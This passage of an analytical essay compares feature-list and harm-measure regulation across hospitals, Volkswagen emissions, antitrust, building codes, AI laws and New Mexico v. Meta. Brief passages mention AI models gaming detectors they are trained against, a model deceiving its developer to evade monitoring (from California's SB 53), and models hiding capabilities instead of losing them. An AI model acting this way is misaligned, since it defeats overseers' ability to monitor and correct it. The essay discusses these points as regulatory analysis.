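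All these results assume that the error has nothing to do with how good the system is. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the worst systems have the largest errors, so the expected true value falls towards its lowest possible level as the required score rises. Cheating could easily produce this pattern, since a company with a harmful product has the most to gain from a false score.

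### Outcomes and features are both proxies

Measures of harm suffer from these problems too, just as feature lists do. A survey records particular people's answers to particular questions at a particular time, not harm in general. A company that must improve teenagers' reported mood might do so by showing them more cheerful videos, while the teenagers continue to lose sleep and see less of their friends.

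Campbell describes an employment office that tried judging staff both by how they worked and by the outcomes. When managers counted the cases each person handled, staff conducted quick and ineffective interviews. Counting job placements instead led staff to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help.

A feature list fails when a company removes a listed feature but keeps its function. Autoplay and endless scrolling both spare the user from deciding whether to continue. If a regulator forbids both, a company could end each video in the middle of a story or send a notification a minute after the user leaves. Developers who train an AI model against a detector can face a similar problem.

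Even a critic who objects to features in themselves is relying on a proxy if her list of features describes something other than what she objects to. For example, if she objects to software that works against its users' own aims, "has endless scrolling" only roughly describes her objection. A ban on hidden cameras in tenants' bedrooms, by contrast, names exactly what is wrong. A landlord can still break the ban by concealing a camera, but he cannot comply with it and still wrong his tenant in the same way.

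### Hospital clocks and diesel engines

England set a target for one patient outcome, delay in emergency departments. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours. According to BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?*, patients sometimes waited 12 hours before the target existed. Nearly twice as many patients were waiting longer than four hours when it was introduced as at the worst point of a winter about ten years later.

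Some of the improvement was not real. The BBC reports that hospitals could keep ambulances queuing outside so the clock did not start. They could also stop the clock by moving patients to an assessment unit. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reports figures that the Conservative Party collected from 111 hospital trusts. These suggested that patients spent an average of 17 hours on such units before being diagnosed and moved to a suitable ward, and that some stayed for 32 days. The party had political reasons to publicize the figures, and the figures do not show how many of these moves were gaming, because some patients need a day's observation.

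England also has an 18-week target for planned treatment. BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off* describes research finding that hospitals near this target seemed to make an effort to reach it and then relaxed. Hospitals far below it apparently did not try. The target gave hospitals no reason to treat someone who had already waited 19 weeks, however ill that person was. The researchers did not study the hospitals' motives, but the pattern disappeared during the pandemic, when most hospitals could not have met the target. This supports the idea that the target caused the pattern.

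None of this shows that England would have been better off without targets. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* defends the emergency target, although hospitals were meeting it for only 79.8% of patients by December 2019.

Emissions tests for cars are closer to a feature list than to a measure of outcomes, because they check a property of the car before anyone breathes its exhaust. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the deception by measuring emissions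 while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

Buyers and regulators could learn almost nothing from the official test about what these cars would emit on the road, whereas the hospital target still produced some real improvement. The difference probably arose because a hospital needs a bed or an ambulance for each waiting patient it hides, so at some point it is easier to treat people faster. Volkswagen had to write its software only once and could then copy it into millions of cars at no extra cost.

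### When maximizing a proxy makes things worse

A target that people game can therefore be better than no target. Sven Neth examines when it is worse in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, several goods matter but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one good eventually means having less of another.

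Under these conditions, anyone who pushes the proxy to its maximum will reduce every uncounted good to its lowest possible level. If any uncounted good were above that level, they could still raise the proxy by cutting that good slightly and using the freed resources to increase a counted one.

This sounds alarming, but it may still be an improvement. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The value of a state is *x* + *y*, neither good can fall below 0, and resources limit what is possible to

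2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best achievable state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A planner who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If she started with 3 units of each, she has reduced the total from 6 to 4.25. But if she started with 2 of each, she has raised it from 4 to 4.25, so using her crude proxy was better than doing nothing.

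Neth proposes two conditions that separate these cases:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is as good as possible, at least one uncounted good is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then falls short of the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some uncounted good is above its minimum now, and every achievable state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then does more harm than leaving things alone.

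The planner's world satisfies Minimal Balance wherever she starts, but it satisfies Actual Balance only if she starts with 3 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a different condition, which Neth rejects partly because it is not satisfied whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Proxies can still do damage in such a world.

Actual Balance is plausible for emergency care. If hospitals cared only about speed and gave up diagnosis, patients would be worse off than under the old long waits. English hospitals never went nearly that far, which illustrates the model's main limitation. It describes where maximization ends, but not how soon the damage begins or whether anyone will maximize for that long. It also leaves out deliberate gaming, which can make a proxy useless long before anyone runs out of resources.

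Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop pursuing a proxy once things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. But people often leave a good out of a proxy because they cannot measure it, so they may not notice when it declines. Another option is to set a minimum standard instead of rewarding ever higher scores. This removes the pressure to go to extremes, but it also gives people little reason to do more than the minimum, as with hospitals under the 18-week target.

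Neth's objection to proxies also differs from that of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls it "value capture" when simple metrics replace people's complex values. According to Neth, Nguyen objects that the metrics distort those values. Neth agrees, but does not think this settles whether using the metrics is bad overall, since people who cannot measure what they care about still have to make decisions. Neth therefore looks for the conditions under which proxies lead to bad outcomes.

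This is close to the disagreement between the two critics of the video feed. Suppose a teacher comes to care only about her pupils' test scores, and by luck they learn just as much as before. Neth's conditions give no reason to object. Someone who thinks the distortion is bad in itself could still object, because the teacher no longer cares whether her pupils understand anything.

### Goals that no metric can fit

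Neth's argument assumes that some achievable state is best, even if nobody can say exactly why. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) points out that the people who choose a metric may not have a coherent goal. For example, if one committee member wants teenagers to spend more time talking to strangers online and another wants them to spend less, any metric that rises when one gets their way will fall when the other does, and better data won't change that.

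Most real disagreements are less extreme. Manheim's main example is education, which might aim to produce satisfying lives, employable workers, curious minds, future scholars or informed citizens. These aims only partly conflict, and the people who set priorities rarely discuss them. Schools are then judged by grades and completion rates, which correlate poorly with any of the aims. Manheim thinks structured discussion can often produce a compromise everyone accepts. Where it cannot, he thinks a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than none.

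"Harm to teenagers" may be a goal of this kind. A mother may count it as harm if her son loses his faith because of what he reads online, while the son counts it as the best thing that ever happened to him. The people who design a survey have to take a side or leave the question out, and a company will then optimize for their choice.

Feature lists have an advantage here, because people can agree on a rule without agreeing on why they want it. The parent and her son might both support a ban on apps that show strangers where a teenager is. But their agreement covers only that rule, so when a company introduces a feature nobody had foreseen, the two have no common goal to help them decide whether to add it to the list.

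### Which kind of proxy resists pressure better

Manheim lists several properties that metrics need, including low cost, quick feedback and resistance to corruption. Four considerations matter most when choosing between a harm measure and a feature list.

| | Harm measure | Feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of faking | High if outsiders record the harm, low if the company runs the survey | High if the feature itself does the harm, low if a substitute works as well |
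| Delay | Often months or years | Often none, since inspectors can check before launch |
| Observability | Poor if the harm is rare, private or has many causes | Good for what appears on screen, poor for hidden code |
| Closeness to what matters | Usually close, except for harms that nobody measures | Only as close as the link between feature and harm |

Whether a proxy fails depends mostly on how hard it is to fake compared with making an honest improvement, because a company will usually choose whichever is easier. Deaths are hard to fake because doctors and registrars outside the company record them, so the easiest way to report fewer deaths is usually to cause fewer. Questionnaire results are easy to fake if the company chooses which users to ask. Features differ in a similar way. Removing lead from petrol removes the harm that the lead was doing, whatever the refiner's motives, but removing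 endless scrolling may achieve little if the company can easily replace it with something that holds people just as long.

A harm measure works better when the harm appears quickly, affects many people and leaves records that the company does not control. It is especially useful when a company could cause the same harm in many ways, because regulators don't have to guess which one it will use next. For example, a regulator who measures sleep does not need to know whether autoplay or notifications kept people awake.

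A feature list works better when the harm is slow, rare or hard to trace to one company, provided the feature has no easy substitute. It also works better when waiting for evidence would let people be seriously harmed. The harms that critics attribute to social media are mostly slow and hard to trace, which favours a list. But most of the features they want to forbid are easy to replace, which favours measuring harm. Neither method is likely to work well alone for social media.

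A regulator can make a list of banned features harder to evade by defining each feature by its effect. A ban on "any design that makes it hard to stop watching" would cover endless scrolling and any replacement with the same effect. But to enforce it, an inspector would have to find out whether people have trouble stopping. That means measuring an outcome, which is slow and uncertain. Rules that describe a feature more precisely are easier to check but also easier to evade.

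Secrecy can make a harm measure harder to game. Manheim suggests keeping a metric secret or choosing it after people have acted, as examiners do when they write new questions each year. A regulator could announce that she will measure children's welfare without saying whether she will ask about sleep, friendships or schoolwork. Companies might call this unfair, and they would eventually learn to predict her choices. A list of forbidden features has to be public, because companies need to know what they must not build.

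Observability also matters because authorities, like companies, have a reason to cheat. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. Anyone with a phone can check whether an app still has autoplay, but few people can check a government's claim that its policy reduced distress among teenagers by 5%.

Using both kinds of proxy makes cheating harder, if the checks are independent. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), if *K* independent checks each detect a false claim with probability *s*, the share of claims that someone can profitably fake is at most (1 − *s*)ᴷ. Three checks that each detect half of all false claims would leave at most 12.5%. A survey that detects 60% of false claims and an inspection that detects 50% would together leave at most 20%. The bound assumes that the penalty for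 a detected fake at least cancels the gain, so it does not hold if the fine is small compared with the profits.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Manheim notes that testing students in more subjects does not stop those who cheat on every test. If a company supplies both the survey data and the code that inspectors read, one dishonest department could falsify both. The road measurements that helped expose Volkswagen worked because the researchers used their own equipment and the cars were not being driven through the test that the software was written to detect.

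## Rules about design and rules about results

A *design rule* forbids or requires a feature, whatever results from it. A *result rule* applies only when someone shows that a harmful result has happened or is likely. Drivers are subject to both. Police can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road, but nobody can sue her for negligence unless she has injured someone or damaged something.

Many laws combine rules about design with rules about results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Addiction to Speech and Press* quotes a Florida statute's list of "addictive features", which includes infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications, live-streaming and counts of other people's reactions. A platform with these features falls under the statute only if at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 spend two hours a day or more on it. Florida therefore has to measure use as well as inspect the app, but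 it does not have to show that the use hurt anyone.

### Comparing the mistakes

Both kinds of rule lead to mistakes, so a legislature has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. Suppose companies launch 1,000 systems, 100 of them bad, and the legislature cares about the next ten years. Each bad system does harm worth *H* every year it runs, and each good system the legislature bans would have done good worth *B* a year.

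Under a design rule, inspectors catch 90 of the bad systems at launch because they have a forbidden feature. But 180 of the 900 good systems have the feature too, so inspectors ban those as well. Under a result rule, it takes five years to collect evidence of harm. Courts then ban 60 of the bad systems, along with 18 good ones that they wrongly blame for harm. The total losses are

design rule: (10 × 10)*H* + (180 × 10)*B* = 100*H* + 1,800*B*

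result rule: (100 × 5 + 40 × 5)*H* + (18 × 5)*B* = 700*H* + 90*B*

The design rule is better when 600*H* exceeds 1,710*B*, that is, when *H* exceeds 2.85*B*. If the yearly harm from a bad system is three times the yearly benefit from a good one, the legislature should ban the feature. If the harm is only twice the benefit, the legislature should wait for the evidence, even though every bad system will then run for five years.

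Changing one assumption at a time moves this threshold.

| Change to the example | The design rule is better when *H* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.85*B* |
| Courts act after one year instead of five | 4.55*B* |
| Courts never act within the ten years | 2*B* |
| The harm is irreversible, and a later ban prevents none of it | 1.9*B* |
| Good systems return three years after a mistaken design ban | 0.75*B* |
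| Only 10 of the 1,000 systems are bad | about 31*B* |

Delay favours the design rule, but less than one might expect. Even if courts never acted, the design rule would do more harm than good when *H* is below 2*B*, because it would ban 180 good systems. In the row on irreversible harm, each bad system does all its damage at launch, and its victims suffer from it for ten years. The threshold is then slightly below 2*B*, because the courts ban 18 good systems without preventing any harm.

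A small chance of disaster also affects the comparison by raising *H*. If each bad system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss worth 10,000*B*, that alone adds 10*B* to *H*, which makes the design rule much better in the original example.

The last two rows matter more than delay. An appeals procedure that readmits good systems to the market but not bad ones makes a design rule much more attractive. But such a procedure is hard to run, because a banned system is not in use and so produces no evidence that it is good. When bad systems are rare, most of the systems banned under even a fairly accurate list of features are good.

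The example treats the number of bad systems as fixed, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, so a result rule can do some good before the first trial. The economist Steven Shavell examined when this works in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well if companies know more about the risks than regulators do, but badly if they can't afford to pay for all the harm or are unlikely to be sued, for instance because the harm appears years later. These considerations conflict for a video feed. Its owner knows far more about it than any regulator, but a teenager who sleeps badly would struggle to prove which of her apps was responsible.

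The calculation also assumes that the feature is only a sign of harm. A critic who objects to the feature itself would not consider it a mistake to ban the 180 systems, because she finds them objectionable too.

### Price-fixing and the rule of reason

American antitrust law has had both kinds of rule for over a century. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements by whether they harm competition on balance, a test called the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit, and the plaintiff can answer that there was a less harmful way to get it.

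A few practices are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If rival companies agree on their prices, a court will hold them liable without asking whether the prices were reasonable or whether any customer paid more.

Judges justify the per se rule against price-fixing by weighing its benefits against its mistakes, although the Latin term ("in itself") suggests that they think price-fixing is wrong apart from its effects. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that a per se rule will condemn some agreements that a full inquiry would have found reasonable. It considered this worthwhile because businesses know what is illegal and trials are shorter.

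The Court has also changed its mind about which practices belong on the list. From 1911 it was illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree with shops on a minimum retail price for its goods. Economists later argued that such agreements can help customers, for example by letting shops afford knowledgeable staff without discounters undercutting them. In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Court voted five to four to judge these agreements under the rule of reason instead. The majority had concluded that they were a weaker sign of harm than earlier judges had thought. That conclusion would not have mattered if the objection had been to the agreements in themselves.

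Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who became a judge, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that courts should worry more about banning good practices than about permitting bad ones. He reasoned that if a court wrongly permits a monopoly, its high prices will attract competitors who gradually undermine it, but a precedent that wrongly bans a useful practice may last for decades. This argument is weaker where competition cannot correct the mistake, such as when users stay on an app only because their friends do, even if a better one exists.

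Plaintiffs find it very hard to win under the rule of reason. Michael Carrier surveyed American rule-of-reason cases from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts disposed of 97% of them because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. This could be because most of these plaintiffs had weak cases or because harm to competition is common but hard to prove, and the survey data can't be used to tell which.

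### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids both deceptive and unfair practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to prove different things about each.

A practice is *unfair* only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is a rule about results, though the words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but that emotional distress ordinarily does not make a practice unfair.

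A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that anyone lost money or was worse off.

Suppose a company advertises its video feed as designed to help people wind down before bed, but its engineers built it to keep them watching. The FTC could call this deceptive without showing that any user slept badly. To call autoplay unfair, the FTC would need evidence that it was likely to cause substantial injury, and the company would reply that users can avoid the injury by switching autoplay off.

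The FTC explains its rule against deception in terms of likely harm, although the law might seem to treat deception as a wrong in itself and unfairness as a harm. In its 1983 statement on deception, the agency reasons that if a false claim affects what people choose, some of them have probably ended up with something they would not otherwise have wanted. Deception is therefore a reliable sign of harm. But the rule also protects a customer who buys the advertised product because of a lie and likes it as much as the one she would have bought otherwise. Someone who thinks that lying wrongs people would say she deserves this protection anyway, while on the FTC's explanation, protecting her is a harmless side effect of a useful rule.

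### Files that nobody sent

Even where a legislature has written a design rule, courts may refuse to let people sue without evidence of harm. The leading American case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), resembles the example of an unread police file on an innocent citizen. The credit agency TransUnion compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, so it marked many innocent people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez learned that he had been marked when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

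Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such a mark on their files. They relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep files accurate and lets consumers sue agencies that do not. During the period in question, TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of these people to lenders and other businesses. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court for the inaccurate files. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no "concrete harm". Justice Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter that its author writes and then leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their own legal rights without proving any further injury.

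The decision concerns only who can sue in federal court. It does not mean TransUnion was entitled to keep inaccurate files, and government agencies can still enforce the Act. The Court also accepted that some intangible injuries are concrete if they resemble injuries for which courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits, such as an intrusion on someone's privacy. The tenant whose landlord secretly watched her could therefore probably sue. So what the Court calls concrete harm includes some of what philosophers call harmless wrongs.

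Freedom of speech is another obstacle in the United States, because video feeds and games consist largely of speech. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the First Amendment protects most features on lists like Florida's, just as it protects a magazine's decision to publish thick monthly issues rather than thin weekly ones. Most users probably enjoy these features, and banning them might achieve little, because platforms could use close substitutes. On this view, the government would need to show harm far more tangible than "addiction" before restricting such features. Evidence that a kind of game drove many players to murder, for example, could perhaps justify banning it.

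Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues, in *From Gods to Google*, agree that the case law has moved in this direction but consider this a problem. They complain that current law allows nearly every regulation of digital technology to be described as a restraint on speech. If courts accept the argument in *Addiction to Speech and Press*, a legislature could still write a ban on autoplay as a design rule, but the government would have to prove harm to defend it. The government would then need the evidence that a result rule requires, although it would have to produce it only once, for the feature in general, rather than against each company.

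### Leaking homes in New Zealand

Building codes offer some evidence about what happens when a country replaces one kind of rule with the other. A prescriptive code specifies how to build, including details such as how to treat timber. A performance code sets requirements for the finished building, such as keeping out rain, and lets builders decide how to meet them. A performance code is only partly a rule about results, because a council can reject a plan before anyone builds it. But often the only way to be sure that a new kind of wall keeps out rain is to build it and see whether it leaks over several years.

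New Zealand adopted a national performance code under its Building Act of 1991, partly to let builders use cheaper and better methods that the old rules did not provide for. In the following years, many builders put up Mediterranean-style houses with little or no roof overhang and smooth cladding fixed directly to the frame. A 1995 standard also allowed them to use untreated pine for framing. When water got behind the cladding, it could not easily drain or dry, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

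This is roughly what Shavell's analysis would predict. The rot stayed hidden for years, and the law stopped owners from suing over building work more than ten years old. By the time many owners discovered the damage, the developers had dissolved their companies, so local councils and the owners bore much of the cost. Liability for leaks did little to deter a developer who expected to dissolve the company before the leaks appeared.

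However, the performance code was probably not the only cause. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), by the political scientist Peter May, attributes much of the crisis to weak accountability. Officials and private certifiers approved new methods without enough evidence that they would work. Vancouver also had thousands of leaking apartments in the 1980s and 1990s, when Canadian building codes were still mostly prescriptive. Those codes presumably did not forbid the combination of features that caused the leaks.

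New Zealand kept its performance code after the crisis but added more detailed instructions. Officials again required treated timber in framing at risk of getting wet, and the standard way of complying now includes a drained cavity behind riskier kinds of cladding. A builder can still propose something else, but must give the council reason to believe it will keep out the rain. This is a sensible compromise for harm that takes years to appear, because people already know the standard features are safe, and anyone who departs from them has to produce evidence.

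### What AI laws require someone to prove

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids a short list of practices outright. One is the use of manipulative AI, under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. To establish a breach, a regulator has to prove four things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
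- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition concerns a feature and the last concerns a result, so neither is enough on its own to breach the article. For example, a chatbot that tricks people into buying one good toothpaste instead of another manipulates them, but probably does not breach the article.

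The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a different kind of ban, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A company breaches it by putting a system on the market if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaches the ban only if their purpose is to produce such material.

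The ban applies without proof of harm to the person in the image, who may never learn that the image exists. The legislators wrote that such material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse", which treats making it as a wrong in itself, and they also cited lasting psychological harm. A supporter could accept the ban for either reason.

The risk of banning acceptable systems helps explain why the EU required proof of harm for manipulation but not for these images. Advertisers, politicians and charities try to influence people, and it is often unclear when influence becomes manipulation. Without the harm condition, the ban might cover much that people accept. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make realistic intimate images of a person who has not agreed to them, and the EU made exceptions for the few who do, such as doctors treating a patient who cannot consent.

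The ban is also fairly hard to evade, because it applies to a kind of image regardless of how the software makes it. It is still quick to enforce, since an inspector can test a system within minutes. Companies may develop models capable of generating such images, but they may not release a system without reasonable safeguards. The EU expects these safeguards to match the state of the art, so a system that complies one year might fall short a few years later.

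California and New York have taken another approach and require developers to report certain events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds. Three of them require that harm has already happened:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
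- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

A developer must report the remaining kind of incident even if no one is injured. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

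New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's reporting duty makes it illegal to have an incident, so a developer that reports a disaster on time has complied. These duties do not replace a ban or a right to compensation, but they could make a later result rule work faster. In the example of 1,000 systems, cutting the delay from five years to one saves 240*H* under the result rule.

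| Law | Status in December 2026 | What someone must prove | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force | A forbidden technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Design and result together |
| EU ban on nudification systems | In force since 2 December | The system's purpose, or a design that foreseeably produces the images without adequate safeguards | Design, judged partly by output |
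| California and New York incident reporting | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | An incident that the developer failed to report in time | Reporting duty, triggered mostly by results in California |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | That a system has a forbidden capability | Design |

### Banning what might lead to superintelligence

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on features more heavily than any of the laws in force. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks,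 or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor would therefore not have to show that the system had tried to disempower anyone.

The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill lists six. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even inside a company. Individuals could face up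 to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

A capability is an internal feature, since a system can have it without using it. But each precursor capability is only an indirect sign of harm. The capacity to automate research matters because it might lead to superintelligence, which matters because it might destroy or disempower people. If either connection is weak, the precursor is a poor reason for a ban.

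The best argument for the bill is that a rule about results could not work here, because if a system disempowered humanity, no court would have the power to ban it. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which also apply before anybody has used a weapon. Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done applies equally to those laws, and few people want those laws to apply only after a weapon has been used.

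Reason's better objection is that the list doesn't separate dangerous systems from the rest. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies are using now. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automating research is enough for the bill to apply.

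If all 1,000 systems in the example had a forbidden trait, inspectors would ban them all. The loss would be 9,000*B*, compared with 700*H* + 90*B* under the result rule, so the design rule would be better only if *H* exceeded about 12.7*B*. Supporters of the bill can accept this because they think a bad system risks killing everyone, which would make *H* enormous. Their case then depends on how likely systems with these traits are to lead to such a disaster, and the list of traits doesn't help to estimate that.

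Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. Whether it could under the bill depends partly on how a company could get a useful system approved. The pause on advanced AI would end once a new federal department had written safety rules, and the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This could work like the appeals procedure in the example, which reduced the threshold from 2.85*B* to 0.75*B*, but only if the department could tell whether a company had removed a capability or merely taught the model not to display it.

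## Addictive design in court in 2026

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in Santa Fe that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had created a public nuisance in New Mexico. He reasoned from the platforms' design to their effects on teenagers in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), but he left most of that design unchanged.

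New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over its design choices and deceptive statements rather than over what users posted, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). A jury considered the deception claims first and found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platforms because nobody had properly told them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known.

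Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public, such as the right to clean air. New Mexico law distinguishes a nuisance *per se*, which is a nuisance in all circumstances, from a nuisance in fact, which becomes one because of its location or operation. Biedscheid never called Meta's platforms a nuisance *per se*. He found them valuable to many people and objected to the way Meta currently operates them, so his ruling depends on the platforms' effects.

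### Features built to hold attention

Biedscheid found that Meta designed its platforms to maximize engagement and that the features it used harm teenagers. These features include autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts, push notifications and the ranking of posts by how likely a user is to engage with them.

Much of the evidence about Meta's aims came from inside the company. A 2020 slide had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". In the same presentation, staff wrote that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable", because the part of the brain that would restrain them is still immature. Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

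Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could rank posts differently, for example by asking users more often what they value or by measuring value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. Meta therefore did not have to rank for engagement to run a personalized feed.

The judgment also covers the software that recommends accounts. In a 2019 document, Meta staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers. This could happen without anyone at Meta intending it. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that this is just as true when a man's interest is little girls.

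### One child in ten

The judge found that New Mexico has a youth mental health crisis. Major depressive episodes among its young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, and the adolescent suicide rate was 31% higher in 2019–23 than in 2009–13. The figures do not show what caused these increases.

On causation, Biedscheid relied on several experts. Zachary Ward, a specialist in computational decision science, gave the most precise estimate. He estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. They made up 21% of all those with at least one concern, which implies that nearly half of the age group had one. The concerns he examined included symptoms of depression and anxiety, disordered eating and sleeping less than eight hours, so they went well beyond diagnosed illness.

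Ward used a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusted for the other influences that the survey had recorded, and reviewed published research, giving priority to strong study designs. He expressed his results as attributable fractions, the share of cases that would not exist without the exposure. The usual formula is

attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *R* is how many times as likely they are to have the problem as people who are not exposed. The judgment does not give Ward's inputs. But if 95% of young people use social media, for example, a fraction of 21% means that users are about 1.28 times as likely as non-users to have a concern.

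The formula gives the number of cases caused by social media only if social media caused the whole difference in risk. If half of the difference exists because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, the fraction falls from 21% to about 12%, and 1 in 10 becomes about 1 in 18. A survey that measures use and symptoms at the same time cannot rule this out, even if the researcher adjusts carefully for family or neighbourhood. Ward's estimate is also large compared with the results of experiments in which people quit social media. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, reducing the share with a concern from 48% to 38% would take an average improvement of about 0.26 standard deviations, while those experiments suggest 0.05 to 0.2.

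Justin McCrary, a witness for Meta, criticized Ward's analysis at the trial, but the judge thought McCrary's own presentation of the data was incomplete. Three other Meta witnesses testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid answered that they had looked at too little of the evidence and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. The second point is weak, because treating patients does not help much in deciding whether a difference in a survey is causal. A better answer is that civil courts decide which explanation the evidence makes more likely and do not need definitive proof.

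A more serious limitation for judging the design is that Ward's estimate covers all social media, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, and does not compare teenagers whose feeds had autoplay with teenagers whose feeds did not. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it cannot show which feature caused the harm, or whether the harm came from something else, such as teenagers seeing pictures of a party they were not invited to.

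### From the features to the harm

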